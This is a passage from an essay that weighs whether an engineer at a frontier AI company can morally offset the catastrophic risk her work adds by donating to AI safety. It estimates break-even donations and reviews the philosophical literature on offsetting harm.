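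She may find it easier to start with what she can give and calculate how low the cost of offsetting the industry would have to be for that to cover her share. With $300,000 of surplus pay, the cost would have to be less than about $21 billion a year. If it were $185 billion, her entire salary would cover about a fifth of her share.

The formula probably exaggerates the higher figures, because it prices every dollar of a huge programme at the average. By the rule of thumb about doublings, the next dollar does more than the dollars that come after it. Going from $1.85 billion a year to ten times that takes 3.3 doublings, and going to a hundred times takes 6.6. The engineer only has to pay for her own small share of those doublings, at today's price:

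break-even donation = her share × fraction × number of doublings × current budget × 0.69

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, which converts doublings into dollars. The required donation is about $60,000 if the field needs ten times its budget and $121,000 if it needs a hundred times. The ordinary formula gives $262,000 and $2.6 million for the same cases. Under the rule of thumb, her gift is worth less each year, but the donation is back within her means, at least while the field's budget stays near its present size.

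The answer also depends on how she combines the possibilities. If she thinks the three original costs are equally likely, a plain average of the donations is $63,000. She should instead average what a dollar achieves, which gives only $11,000. But nearly all of that reduction comes from the $0.3 billion case, which this year's spending has made hard to believe. Without it, the answer is about $65,000. Since one optimistic scenario can make the required donation look small, she should look hardest at whichever assumption is most convenient for her.

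Other adjustments are smaller. With the earlier 60–40 split on whether her company adds to the risk, her expected harm falls to a fifth of what it was, and the donation she needs to make falls from $42,000 to about $8,500. If funging reduced the value of her gift by 13%, as in the earlier example, she would need to give $49,000 to achieve what $42,000 would have done. If she would have given $20,000 a year from the outside job, she has to give $69,000 in total, because only the amount above $20,000 counts.

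Using 0.3 raises too little money if everyone does it. If all 21,200 people in this imaginary industry made the same calculation and each gave $42,000, they would raise $900 million, but offsetting the industry costs $3 billion. Each of them correctly leaves out the work that others would do anyway, so nobody pays to offset that work. An engineer who wants to pay her full share, and not just for the difference she makes, would set the fraction to 1 and give $142,000.

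### What people in the field have guessed

In 2026, an OpenAI researcher suggested on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, that safety staff at AI companies should pledge not to do capability work. One reader preferred a pledge to offset some of the harm of capability work by donating to AI safety. The reader asked what share of their salary staff would have to donate to make the overall effect neutral, and listed possible answers from 1% to 200%.

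Another commenter guessed about 100% of salary on average, with a lot of variation between people, reasoning that a unit of safety work does perhaps 20 times as much good as a unit of capability work does harm, but that safety work is hard to buy. If donations bought safety work as easily as salaries buy capability work, 5% of salary would be enough. A guess of 100% implies that a donated dollar buys only a twentieth as much safety work as a dollar of salary buys capability work. That is a very pessimistic view of safety charities, although it may be fair for a group that has money and can't find anyone to hire.

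For the engineer, donating 100% would mean giving away $550,000 and having no income left to live on. By this commenter's estimate, she can't offset the job's harm unless she has savings or does less harm than average. In another discussion on the same forum, someone guessed that one new safety researcher of median ability offsets about 100 new capability researchers. If a safety researcher costs $200,000 a year, each capability researcher would need to donate $2,000 a year. That is less than 1/200 of the engineer's donation under the first estimate. Neither commenter offered much evidence.

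The reader who proposed the pledge favoured 10%. The reader estimated that spending on capability work was roughly 1,000 times spending on safety, and that the ratio would eventually fall to 10 to 1 if every employee gave a tenth of their pay. That calculation assumes AI companies spend all their money on salaries, but most of it goes on computing power. Four companies with Anthropic's staff costs would spend about $27 billion a year on staff in total, so a 10% pledge would raise $2.7 billion. Added to this year's $1.85 billion, that would bring safety spending to about $4.6 billion. With $600 billion of spending on AI, the ratio would fall from about 320 to 1 to about 130 to 1.

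A spending ratio can't show how much anyone should give. A dollar spent on chips and a dollar spent on research into controlling AI do not have equal and opposite effects, so a ratio of 10 to 1 has no special significance. The proposal makes more sense as a way of raising money. It would more than double what the field receives, and $2.7 billion is close to the $3 billion in the middle case above.

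A third participant objected that someone who works on safety at an AI company and then donates to AI safety is not offsetting anything, because the job and the donation depend on the same view of what makes AI safer, and if that view is wrong, both fail. The engineer is in a slightly better position, since she already thinks her job does harm and is relying only on the donation. But she could still be wrong about the donation, for example if safety research speeds up AI more than she expects.

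### If no sum would make AI safe

One commenter in the discussion bluntly argued that nothing offsets creating a technology that ends the world, and that many other harms have no practical offset because the true price is far higher than people who buy offsets expect to pay. Dickens would partly agree. His model assumes that enough money could make AI safe, but he thinks this is clearly false and included it only because the calculation does not work without it.

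The last term in the formula, the amount of money needed to cancel the whole industry's harm, is used only to estimate what one dollar achieves. If no amount could cancel that harm, the term and the break-even donation are both infinite, even though the engineer only has to offset the harm she adds. Suppose that donations could never remove more than a fifth of the danger from AI companies. One engineer adds far less than a fifth, so her money might still remove more danger than she adds.

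She can therefore leave out the total and compare the two small effects directly:

break-even donation = risk added by a year of her work ÷ risk removed per dollar

Under the earlier assumptions about her role, she speeds up the whole industry by about 0.01%, so a year of her work brings dangerous systems forward by about 53 minutes. Suppose that a full year's delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Her 53 minutes would then add 2 in a million to the risk, or 0.6 in a million after multiplying by 0.3 for replaceability. The forum post on Anthropic's ownership gives a guess that donating $1 million lowers the risk by 1.5 in a million. To offset the risk she adds, she would have to donate 0.6 ÷ 1.5 × $1 million, or $400,000 a year.

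That is nearly ten times the middle figure from the other method, and more than her surplus pay. If a year's delay is worth only 0.2 percentage points, the required donation falls to $40,000. The estimate is still uncertain, but it now depends on how much safer the world would be with another year to prepare, which she may have views about. Someone who fears AI enough to worry about this job probably thinks a year would help a good deal.

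Despite this objection, the calculation still works for one person, as long as an extra dollar lowers the risk a little. It would not work if every engineer in the industry relied on donating, because the first donors can pay for the cheapest ways of reducing the danger, and if there is a limit to what money can do, the industry would eventually reach it. The calculation also fails for someone who thinks that safety charities achieve nothing, or that extra time is very valuable. If a year's delay would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, the engineer would have to give $2 million a year, more than the $550,000 the job pays.

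## Whether a donation can make a harmful act permissible

Suppose the engineer gives $42,000 a year, and the gift removes as much risk as her work adds. Premise 5, that she may do the harm because she also does the good, still needs an argument. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson show why with the case of Marvin, who enjoys arson. He burns down a house, killing the family of six inside. He then gives a large sum to an organisation that makes new buildings in poor countries safer from fire, which prevents at least as many deaths. Marvin has still plainly done something terrible. If a donation can justify the engineer's job, her case must differ from his in some morally relevant way.

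### Four kinds of offsetting

John and colleagues classify offsets by what they do for the victim. In their example, Hiroki drops a brick above Gemma's foot, and he might then do any of four things:

- Prevent the harm. He catches the brick before it lands.
- Compensate the victim. The brick breaks a bone, and he pays Gemma's hospital bills and helps her around the house.
- Avert similar harm to other people. He does nothing for Gemma but gives to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet.
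- Do unrelated good. He gives to UNICEF, which helps mothers and children in poor countries.

If Hiroki was certain to catch the brick, he has arguably done nothing wrong. If he breaks Gemma's foot, he owes her compensation, but his willingness to pay did not entitle him to drop the brick. The gifts to charity do nothing for her. Marvin's gift is like the one for bricklayers, since it protects other people from the kind of harm he did to the family.

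People who offset a harm nearly always pick a cause that resembles it. Someone who eats meat gives to an animal charity, and a firm that pollutes one habitat restores another. John and colleagues doubt that the resemblance matters in itself, because Gemma gains no more from safer boots than from UNICEF. They think it may matter as a signal, because people who have contributed to a harm should show that they oppose it, which can help others organise against it. That would give the engineer some reason to choose an AI safety group over malaria nets, but it would not make her job permissible.

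### The impossibility result

It is tempting to say that Marvin's crime is simply too serious, and that protecting other people can still make up for smaller wrongs. John and colleagues argue that this position is unstable. They list five principles, all of which seem true:

- Minimal Offsetting: at least one act that would otherwise be wrong becomes permissible if the person also averts similar harm to others.
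- No Extreme Offsets: some acts are so wrong that nothing could offset them.
- Non-Arbitrariness: if a person can offset one act, a person can also offset an act that is only negligibly worse, perhaps with a larger gift.
- Transitivity: the ranking of wrongs is consistent. If arson is no less serious than theft, and theft is no less serious than lying, then arson is no less serious than lying.
- Deontic Density: if one act is noticeably worse than another, some possible act falls between them.

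The proof starts with an act that a gift can offset, such as causing a paper cut. Given Transitivity and Deontic Density, there is a series of acts from the paper cut to mass murder, each very slightly worse than the last. By Non-Arbitrariness, if some gift offsets one act in the series, some gift also offsets the next. Some gift therefore offsets mass murder, which No Extreme Offsets rules out, so at least one of the five principles must be false.

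John and colleagues abandon Minimal Offsetting. They point out that donating to an anti-bullying charity doesn't make it permissible to punch a colleague in the face. They suspect that people confuse having a duty to offset an act with the act being permissible. Someone who has taken a needless flight probably ought to pay for an offset, but it does not follow that the flight was permissible. By the same reasoning, an engineer who takes the AI job ought to donate, but she has still acted wrongly.

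The other options look worse to John and colleagues. Giving up No Extreme Offsets would let Marvin buy permission to burn the house. Giving up Transitivity is hard to justify, because seriousness seems to work like any other scale. Giving up Deontic Density would mean that there are large gaps in seriousness between groups of wrongs, so a gift might offset everything below a gap and nothing above it. John and colleagues reply that acts with different levels of risk fill the gap. An act with a 1% chance of killing someone is less serious than murder, an act with a 2% chance is slightly more serious than the first, and so on up to certainty. The engineer's work belongs near the bottom of this scale, since a year of it added 0.6 in a million to the chance of catastrophe in the earlier example.

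Non-Arbitrariness seems the easiest of the five to doubt. The proof has the same form as the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else, yet removing all the grains one by one does. People usually conclude that the word "heap" has a vague boundary, rather than that there are no heaps. The phrase "an act that a gift could offset" may have a vague boundary too.

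John and colleagues make a cut-off sound absurd by imagining that $10,000 offsets breaking a colleague's arm, while millions could not offset breaking it very slightly worse. But the required donation could rise gradually. Suppose each wrong has a seriousness *s* from 0 to 100, and offsetting it takes $10,000 × *s* ÷ (100 − *s*). Offsetting an act at 50 then costs $10,000, an act at 99 costs $990,000, and an act at 99.99 costs about $100 million. At 100, no sum is enough. This still breaks Non-Arbitrariness, but hardly anyone could afford to offset the acts just below the line, so the line no longer looks so strange. The proof gives defenders of offsetting a reason to explain where the limit comes from, but it doesn't show that they can't.

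In *Can we offset immorality?* (2016), Askell then thought that people could at best offset trivial wrongs. The essayist Scott Alexander replied that triviality is the wrong test. He can't imagine anyone objecting if the owner of a power station that emits a million tonnes of carbon a year offset it by preventing 1.1 million tonnes elsewhere. Spitting in a stranger's face does far less damage, yet he thinks a donation to stop other people spitting would not excuse it. He explains the difference by saying that people can make up for making the world worse, but not for breaking the moral rules that members of a community rely on each other to keep. He allows exceptions for enormous benefits, such as curing all cancer.

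By this test the engineer can probably offset her work, since no generally accepted rule forbids it. Alexander himself acknowledged that if campaigners are trying to establish a rule against eating meat, people who eat it and pay to offset it hinder them, and the payments do not repair that. Similarly, Remmelt Ellen hopes that people who fear AI will refuse these jobs together, and an engineer who takes one and donates makes that harder. A worse problem is that a community's rules may be bad. In a society that accepted slavery, Alexander's test would apparently have let a slave trader offset his trade. What a community tolerates is not a good guide to what is permissible, especially when the harm falls on people outside the community or not yet born.

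### Whether carbon offsets prevent harm

John and colleagues' proof does not apply when the harm is prevented. Hiroki may drop the brick and catch it whether or not all five principles are true, so a defender of offsetting can avoid the problem by showing that the donation stops the harm from happening. The philosopher John Broome made this argument about carbon offsetting in *Climate Matters* (2012). The climate responds to the total amount of greenhouse gas, regardless of which molecules make it up. In Broome's view, someone who adds a tonne and removes a tonne therefore does no harm, and so does nobody an injustice.

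Injustice matters to Broome because he thinks that each of us has a duty to every other person not to harm them, and that this duty usually outweighs the general duty to do good. Stefánsson shows in *Should I offset or should I do more good?* how much good people may forgo by putting this duty first. An average American can offset a lifetime's emissions for about $6,000, which saves between six months and seven years of life in total, spread over billions of people. The same $6,000 would save one or two people from malaria, mostly young children, and each would gain more than 57 years of life. Broome still thinks the traveller should buy the offset, because he holds that morality does not normally let people act unjustly to do more good.

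Stefánsson denies that the offset avoids the injustice. Weather is so sensitive to small changes that emitting carbon in one place and removing it later in another will change where and when storms strike. Some people will lose homes they would otherwise have kept, and others will be spared. The offset does nothing for those who lose their homes, so the traveller has not done what she owed them. Stefánsson concludes that if the money will help strangers either way, it should go where it helps most. John and colleagues use the same facts about weather to put the carbon offsetter in Marvin's category. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) replies that offsetting may satisfy some, if not all, of the duties we owe to particular people, and that this is still a reason to prefer it.

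The most persuasive defence of Broome's conclusion appeals to risk instead of harm. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity imagine a lottery that decides who will suffer some harm. Each person has a numbered ball in a bag, and somebody shakes the bag just before the draw. This will probably change who loses, but it makes nobody's chances worse, so the shaker has imposed no risk. Barry and Cullity think emitting and offsetting can be like this, if the person buys enough offsets at the right times.

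They contrast two boaters. Meg's boat leaks poison into a river, and she runs a machine that removes the same amount from that river. Greg's boat leaks too, but he runs his machine in a different river. He makes one town's water more dangerous and another's less, so the people of the first town can reasonably complain about him, while nobody can make that complaint about Meg. Stefánsson thinks that carbon offsetters resemble Greg, but he can't name a group whose chances they have made worse, apart from people who live in the interval before the offset takes effect. Barry and Cullity calculate that this interval matters little. Broome estimates that a lifetime of emissions takes away about six months of life, but the gas stays in the air for over 1,000 years. If each offset comes a year late, the harm is about a thousandth as large, or four hours.

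Baras adds in *Carbon Offsetting* that if Broome's account of the weather is right, nobody can avoid changing who suffers from it. A person who emits nothing and removes carbon will also cause some storms and prevent others, so the fact that offsetting does this is no reason to prefer the alternative.

John and colleagues also give a counterexample to the appeal to risk. Carolina, a mercenary, fires into the air so that her bullets will land on a crowd of civilians half a minute later. She then has second thoughts and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. She doesn't know whom the bullets will hit or who will pick up the vest, and the vest lowers each person's chance of dying by as much as her bullets raised it. She has still clearly done wrong. John and colleagues say that her acts have the same causal structure as carbon offsetting, so a principled view that condemns one must condemn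 the other. But Carolina, unlike the traveller, means to kill people, and many of the moral views they have in mind treat that difference as important. The case shows that equal chances do not excuse an attempt to kill, but it is weaker evidence about harm that someone foresees and does not want.

### Adding to a danger and taking away from it

Deigan (2021), in *Offsetting Harm*, agrees with Stefánsson that offsetting doesn't prevent harm, but argues that it can be permissible anyway. Suppose a villain's machine is about to give someone an electric shock, and the more weight there is on its scale, the more the shock will hurt. The scale holds seven one-pound weights. A bystander who wants a blue weight puts her own one-pound red weight on the scale and takes a blue one off. The red weight makes the shock worse than it would be without it, but the victim has no more to complain about than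 if the bystander had walked past.

If she stops the machine and then gives the victim an identical shock herself, he feels the same pain as before, but this time she has wronged him. Deigan concludes that the usual rule against doing harm should be revised slightly, to forbid adding to a harm on balance, counting everything one does. A person may add to a harmful process if she also reduces that same process by at least as much, but she may not prevent one harm and cause another in its place.

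One of Deigan's examples is very close to the engineer's plan. Somebody has poisoned a well, and anyone who drinks from it will get a headache. A second person adds 10 milligrams of poison along with an enzyme that neutralises at least that much. A footnote explains that she is paid $1,000 to add the poison and has to pay $950 for the enzyme, which is why she doesn't just add the enzyme. Deigan thinks she acts permissibly.

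Baras has a different intuition. He thinks that putting poison in water and taking it out is worse than leaving the water alone, because it involves a person in a harmful scheme. He also imagines being rich and wanting a private jet, knowing that if he doesn't buy it, someone else will and will pollute slightly less with it. He thinks buying the jet would be wrong, though he would change his mind if buying it greatly reduced pollution. An engineer who thinks like Baras would want her gift to remove much more risk than her work adds.

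Paying someone else not to release poison is harder to defend than removing the poison you release. In an example from Barry and Cullity's earlier work, A wants to go boating, which would release 100 units of poison into a river and on average kill one person downstream. His neighbour Ned is about to do the same. A pays Ned to stay at home and goes boating himself. The river is no dirtier than if Ned had gone instead, but Barry and Cullity compare it with a river that neither man pollutes, because Ned should not have polluted it either. They therefore accept "offsetting by sequestering", which removes the harmful substance, and reject "offsetting by forestalling", which stops someone else from releasing it.

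Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, thinks this rule can make things worse for the people it protects. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of poison, A and Ned would each add 100 by boating, and A has $100 to spend. If A spends it all on extracting 100 units and both of them go boating, the river ends up with 1,100. If he instead pays Ned $50 to stay at home and spends the other $50 on extracting 50 units, it ends up with 1,050. Barry and Cullity's rule permits the first plan and forbids the second, although the second costs A no more and is safer for everyone downstream.

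Berkey proposes that A must spend at least what it would cost to extract all his own poison, because other people's bad behaviour should not make boating cheaper for him. A must use the money in whatever way reduces the danger most. Carbon offsets are cheap largely because so few people buy them, so by the same reasoning Berkey thinks travellers should pay the much higher price that offsets would have if everyone bought them.

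### What kind of offset an AI safety gift is

None of these philosophers discusses jobs in AI, so applying their categories to the engineer extends their work in a way that some of them might reject.

For the risk of catastrophe, donating is fairly similar to prevention. Nearly everyone is exposed to that risk, and a gift that lowers it does so for nearly everyone. If the gift is large enough, each person's total risk is no higher than if the engineer had stayed out of the industry. She is then like Meg, who cleans the river she pollutes, and unlike Greg.

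Her case is better than the traveller's in one respect. Carbon offsets may save one family from a flood and leave another to drown, but an AI catastrophe that kills everybody leaves no second group. Very probably, neither her work nor her gift will determine whether such a catastrophe happens, but if one of them does, everyone will die because of her work or live because of her gift. She is never in the position of Carolina, whose bullet kills one civilian while her vest saves another. So the objection that offsetting sacrifices some people for others has much less force here, though it still applies to disasters that would kill only part of the population.

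Hiroki catches the very brick he set in motion, whereas the engineer's donation pays for research that may not work. If her project turns out to be the one that brought a fatal system forward, and the research she funded has failed, her donation will not have stopped anything. She can say only that, on the best evidence she had, nobody's chances were worse. John and colleagues call this "ex ante" prevention, meaning prevention judged before the outcome is known, and they do not think it is enough.

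The comparison is weakest on timing. Her work speeds up AI within months, while research may take years to reduce the danger. Suppose her job slightly increases the risk from 2028, and her gift reduces it by the same amount from 2033. Someone who dies in 2031 would bear the extra risk without benefiting from the gift. In *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, Mintz-Woo (2024) similarly argues that a delay before carbon is offset can increase risk. Barry and Cullity could set the delay aside because a year is a thousandth of the time over which carbon does its damage. If dangerous AI is five years away, a year's delay is a fifth of the time that remains. A gift that acts quickly, such as one to a group already testing new models, would come closer to cancelling her contribution to the risk.

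Another doubt comes from Deigan's view that a person may not trade one aspect of a harm for another without the victim's consent, for example by making an electric shock weaker but longer. The engineer's work would make a catastrophe both sooner and more likely. A gift to alignment research could make it less likely, but would not usually delay it. It is unclear whether timing and likelihood are different aspects in Deigan's sense, since his cases all involve a harm that is certain to happen.

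The engineer also knows much less than Meg about how much good is needed to offset her harm. Meg can measure the poison her machine removes, but estimates of the engineer's break-even donation ranged from $4,200 to $2.6 million. Baras cites an argument by the philosopher Lara Buchak that reasonable people differ in how much risk they will accept, so anyone who imposes risks on strangers should assume those strangers are cautious. If so, a donation that balances the harm on average is too small, because it may well fall short, and other people would suffer if it did.

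Her choice of charity also matters. Alignment research that makes any company's models safer is like the machine that cleans the river. Paying for a campaign to stop a rival's project is more like paying Ned to stay at home while she takes out her own boat. Under Barry and Cullity's rule, such a campaign could not justify her own work, even if it succeeded. A campaign for a law that would stop her company too seems different, since that would close the river to everybody. Berkey would let her count some of what the campaign against the rival achieves, but only if she spent at least as much as it would cost to remove her own share of the danger directly. If no research can make AI safe, there is no machine to clean the river, and Berkey thinks that nobody may then go boating, even if they pay Ned to stay at home. This is a problem for an engineer who wants to justify her job by donating but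 thinks that only a pause would work.

Berkey's view about cheap offsets would also require her to donate more. If the field needs ten times its present budget, her share costs about $60,000 a year at today's prices but $262,000 at the average cost. She can pay the lower price only because so few of her colleagues pay for their own shares, and on Berkey's view she is not allowed to take advantage of that.

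AI also harms particular people long before any catastrophe. A translator loses her clients to a chatbot, a fraudster uses a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's bank account, or a patient dies after following a model's bad advice. A gift to alignment research does not restore the translator's income. For her, it is an unrelated good, like Hiroki's gift to UNICEF. If the research makes models more truthful, the gift might prevent similar harm to other patients, but it does not help the one who died.

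The engineer could reply that the translator also gains from a lower risk of catastrophe, and may gain more than she loses. But if the gift only cancels the risk the engineer's work adds, the translator gains nothing overall. Even if the gift reduces the risk further, it offsets her loss with a different kind of benefit, which Deigan's rule does not allow.

These harms may need a different defence, and some have one. A company that wins customers with a better product doesn't usually wrong its competitors, so the translator's loss may call for state help rather than an apology from the engineer. The fraudster is far more to blame for the fraud than someone who made training runs more efficient. The patient's death is harder to defend if the company knew that its model gave dangerous advice. The engineer could give to people in these situations, although she would rarely know whom her own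 work had affected. The $42,000 covered only the risk of catastrophe, so anything she owes for these harms is additional.

### A clean record or the most good

Even if acts are judged only by their results, a donation can fail to make a harmful act permissible. Foerster (2019), in *Moral Offsetting*, applies the main moral theories to the example of Jeff, who eats meat and gives $200 a year more than he otherwise would to animal charities. Jeff could do better by giving the $200 and not eating meat. If he is required to choose the best of all his options, eating meat is therefore wrong however much he gives.

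The answer changes if we compare Jeff's choice with what he would actually do otherwise. If he became a vegetarian he would keep the $200, so eating meat and donating may be no worse than the realistic alternative. Philosophers call this view actualism, and Askell found it plausible in 2016. She compares it to deciding whether to go to the cinema when she has student papers to grade tonight. She could do both, but she knows that she would come home and fall asleep, so she should stay in. But actualism lets people use one fault to excuse another. Jeff is allowed to eat meat only because he would be too stingy to donate if he stopped.

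Foerster finds other views that leave room for offsetting. On one view, a person must do enough good over a whole life, so a large gift could make up for a bad act. On another, the right moral rules are those that would do the most good if people accepted them, and a rule that allows offsetting might be one of them because more people would obey it. Kant's ethics arguably leaves no room for offsetting deliberate harm, because treating one person with respect doesn't make it acceptable to use another.

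A lot depends on whether the engineer could make the gift without the job. Foerster counts an act as offsetting only if the person could have done the good without the harm. If the only way to reach five people in danger is to tread on someone's foot, treading on it is part of the rescue. John and colleagues likewise set aside cases where someone can afford to offset only because of the harmful act, such as a business trip by air that earns the traveler a great deal. They think such cases are rare and are choices of the lesser evil.

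Earning to give in AI isn't one of these rare cases if the engineer donates $42,000, because she could give that much from an outside salary of $250,000 and still live well. Her gift is then ordinary offsetting, and the simplest objection is that she could do the good without the harm. A gift of $300,000 is different because she could not make it from the outside job. The more she gives, the less her plan resembles Marvin's and the more it resembles the rescue, although she still has to show that the good her gift does is worth the harm her job does.

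Even if the job remains wrong, donating may affect how much she is to blame. Foerster thinks this depends on her motive. A donor who only wants to keep her own record clean deserves little credit, because a clean record is not what makes the gift good. She deserves more if she wants the world to be no worse for her having worked in AI, since she presumably wants this because she cares about the people in it.

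Claire Zabel argues in a 2016 essay that offsetting misdirects people's attention to the harm they have caused, when much of the world's suffering is nobody's doing. She also thinks it depends on an arbitrary choice of whom to help. Someone who buys milk from a badly treated cow could help that cow, cows in general, all farmed animals, or whoever a donation would help most. Zabel would choose the last, regardless of the harm the donor had caused. By this reasoning, the engineer should give to malaria nets if they do more good than AI safety research, and she has no special reason to stop once she has offset her own harm.

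Alexander replied that most people set aside some money for charity and keep the rest for themselves. An offset paid for with the money they keep replaces something like a new bicycle, not a better donation, and it seems odd to object to the offset but not to the bicycle. Jeffrey Ladish's 2023 post *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* similarly argues that offsetting is much better than contributing to a harm and doing nothing about it, and that it is a way of noticing one's part in the harm. Zabel mainly objected to people promoting offsets as a way to do the most good, so she and Alexander disagree less than they seem to.

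Alexander's defence works for someone who already has a subscription and wonders whether to pay a little extra, but it is less helpful to someone choosing a job. If the engineer gives exactly $42,000, the risk of catastrophe is the same as it would have been without her, and she is $258,000 a year better off before tax. Zabel would ask what that $258,000 could do.

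## Tests for taking a harmful job

80,000 Hours has published a procedure for decisions like the engineer's. Its default is to refuse any job that directly causes significant harm, even if the job seems to do more good overall. The default applies only to serious harm because nobody can avoid harm completely. Doctors make fatal mistakes, and harvesting the grain that vegans eat kills field mice. The default also has exceptions.

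There are five reasons for the default:

- The job may violate people's rights, which most ethicists would allow only in exceptional circumstances.
- It probably has hidden costs, such as damage to the worker's reputation and character.
- The worker has probably overestimated the benefits. People who did harm for a greater good have a terrible record.
- The worker may be wrong about ethics. In a survey of 931 philosophers, only 24% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism.
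- A harmless job that is almost as good is often available.

The third reason is a particular problem for the engineer. If she compares many jobs and charities, the combination that looks best is likely to be one she has overestimated, and her estimates are so rough that the error could be very large.

80,000 Hours then distinguishes four scenarios.

| Scenario | Comparable case | Advice |
|---|---|---|
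| The job does more harm than good | Killing three people to save one | Refuse |
| It does more good than harm but is arguably impermissible | Killing one patient to save five | Refuse |
| It does more good than harm and is permissible | Telling a lie to save three lives | Take it if nothing else is better |
| The work is not harmful after all | Saving three lives when you could have saved four | Take it if nothing else is better |

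The engineer believes her work is harmful, so she can't rely on the last scenario. Her calculations were about avoiding the first. The main difficulty is telling the second scenario from the third.

### The steps and the thresholds

For this, 80,000 Hours suggests three steps.

1. Compare the benefits with the harms, including the hidden ones. If the benefits are not larger, refuse.
2. If you are highly confident that the benefits are at least 100 times the harms, they plausibly outweigh the other moral objections.
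3. If the benefits are between 1 and 100 times the harms, consider whether you would be harming people as a means to your end, whether they have not consented, whether one group is exploiting another, and whether the arrangement is unjust. If the answer to any of these is yes, you should probably refuse.

The figure of 100 depends on a person's moral views. Someone close to consequentialism might accept 10, and someone with stricter views might want more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, 2 to 5 times may be enough. 80,000 Hours bases these numbers on "our rough impression of the literature" and does not derive them. The numbers are also meant for a worker who knows how large the harms and benefits are, so anyone who is guessing needs a bigger margin.

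The theory behind these tests is threshold deontology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes as the view that moral rules hold until obeying them would be disastrous. A person may not torture someone innocent to save two lives, but perhaps may do so to save a thousand. In *Deontology at the Threshold*, Larry Alexander pointed out the odd result that rescuers one life short of the threshold could drag another person into danger and then be allowed to kill an innocent person to save everybody else. It is also hard to explain why the threshold should be 1,000 lives and not 900.

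A threshold measured in lives saved would be much too easy for the engineer to pass. In one of the earlier estimates, a year of her work added 0.6 in a million to the risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe killed all eight billion people, that would be 4,800 expected deaths. A break-even donation would prevent as many deaths as her work caused, on average, so she would pass a threshold of a thousand lives without making the world any safer.

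A ratio avoids this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the threshold rises with how serious the wrong is, the theory may be equivalent to a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to what a person does herself. On this reading, a harm counts 2 to 5 times as much when the person foresees it and perhaps 100 times as much when she uses it as a means. These weights are guesses, but they make more sense than a rule that suddenly stops applying at the thousandth life.

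### Applying the tests

In MacAskill's *Doing Harm Through Law?*, a lawyer works for a drug company and helps it suppress cheap generic medicines that poor people need. She wants only the salary, which she donates, and would switch to a harmless job if it paid as much. MacAskill concludes that the harm is a side effect. The engineer's case is similar, because the company would still pay her if AI turned out to be perfectly safe. She intends to speed up training but not to cause the harm that may result, just as the pilot who bombs an arms factory intends the explosion but not the civilian deaths. The lower range of 2 to 5 therefore seems right for her.

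Some deontologists would be less lenient, because they care about what a person predicts or causes as well as what she intends. The worker might reply that she only hastens a catastrophe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some deontologists permit hastening a death that is about to happen anyway, as when a rescuer cuts the rope to a falling climber who would otherwise drag him down too. But if she thinks catastrophe is that certain, donating to prevent it is pointless. If she doesn't, her work makes it more likely as well as sooner.

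She fails the consent test. A poker player agrees to the risk of losing, and a patient agrees to an operation that may go wrong, but nobody has asked the eight billion people whom AI might kill. Taken literally, step 3 therefore requires her to refuse the job. That seems too strict, since drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission either. A fairer test is whether people would agree if she could ask them. They might if her donation made them clearly safer. If it only offset the risk her job added, they would have no reason to agree, and a cautious person would worry that she had miscalculated.

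The standard example of exploitation is a sweatshop, where the workers may be better off with it than without it but the owner takes most of the gain. The engineer doesn't have a sweatshop owner's power over the people she puts at risk, and many of them will benefit from AI. Still, if she gives $42,000 and keeps the rest of her surplus pay, she gains a great deal while everyone else is no safer. This is perhaps unfair rather than exploitative, and it becomes less unfair the more she gives.

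She may find it hardest to show that she could not earn similar money elsewhere. The earlier calculations assumed an outside offer of $250,000, but an engineer whom a frontier company wants to hire could probably look for better-paid work. 80,000 Hours says that quantitative trading (using mathematical models to trade) and founding a technology company pay especially well but are very competitive. It sees little wrong with a hedge fund that profits at other investors' expense, because most of those investors are rich and know the risks.

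If a trading firm offered her $400,000, the AI job would add only $150,000 to what she could give. If it offered $550,000, the AI job would add nothing, and she could give just as much without doing the harm. *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* argued that most machine-learning engineers have so many other options that choosing capability research seems morally wrong. MacAskill's defence of the lawyer also depends on her willingness to switch. An engineer who turned down equal pay in trading could hardly say that she worked in AI for the sake of her donations.

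### What the thresholds would cost

A break-even donation fails at the first step because its benefits only equal the known harm, so any hidden harm makes the total negative. The next table uses four of the earlier break-even estimates to show how much the engineer would have to give each year to do 2, 5 or 100 times as much good as harm.

| Break-even donation | 2 times | 5 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
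| $4,200 | $8,400 | $21,000 | $420,000 |
| $42,000 | $84,000 | $210,000 | $4.2 million |
| $60,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 | $6 million |
| $400,000 | $800,000 | $2 million | $40 million |

Her $300,000 of surplus pay would cover 5 times the harm in the first three cases, ignoring tax. She could reach 100 times only in the first case, and would then have $130,000 a year left before tax. In the middle case, giving away all her surplus would do about 7 times as much good as harm. The finance worker's donation did more than 50 times as much good as harm, and 80,000 Hours still thought this might not be enough to override other moral objections.

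A defender's best reply is that these thresholds come from cases where some people suffer so that others can benefit. The surgeon's patient gains nothing from the operation that kills him. The engineer's donation, like the enzyme in Deigan's poisoned well, lowers the same risk that the job raises, and for the same people. This reply is a good reason to reject the figure of 100, but it does not cover people whom AI harms in other ways, such as the translator who lost her clients, or anyone who dies before the research produces results.

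A defender could also point to doubt about whether the company does harm. The earlier 60–40 split lowered the break-even donation to about $8,500, so $300,000 would do about 35 times as much good as harm. Doubts about the charity would lower that ratio, though. The range of 2 to 5 is hard to reject because even someone who only wants to cancel her own harm should leave room for error, and 5 times leaves little room when the estimates differ by a factor of several hundred.

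### Harms the calculation leaves out

The break-even donation covers only the risk that the engineer's own work adds. 80,000 Hours also lists possible damage to a worker's reputation, character, motivation and career prospects, and to other people's sense of what is acceptable. The damage to her career prospects is the least worrying of these, because 80,000 Hours rates frontier companies among the best places to gain skills and contacts in AI. She might still find it harder to work later for a government or an independent evaluator, especially if she keeps her shares.

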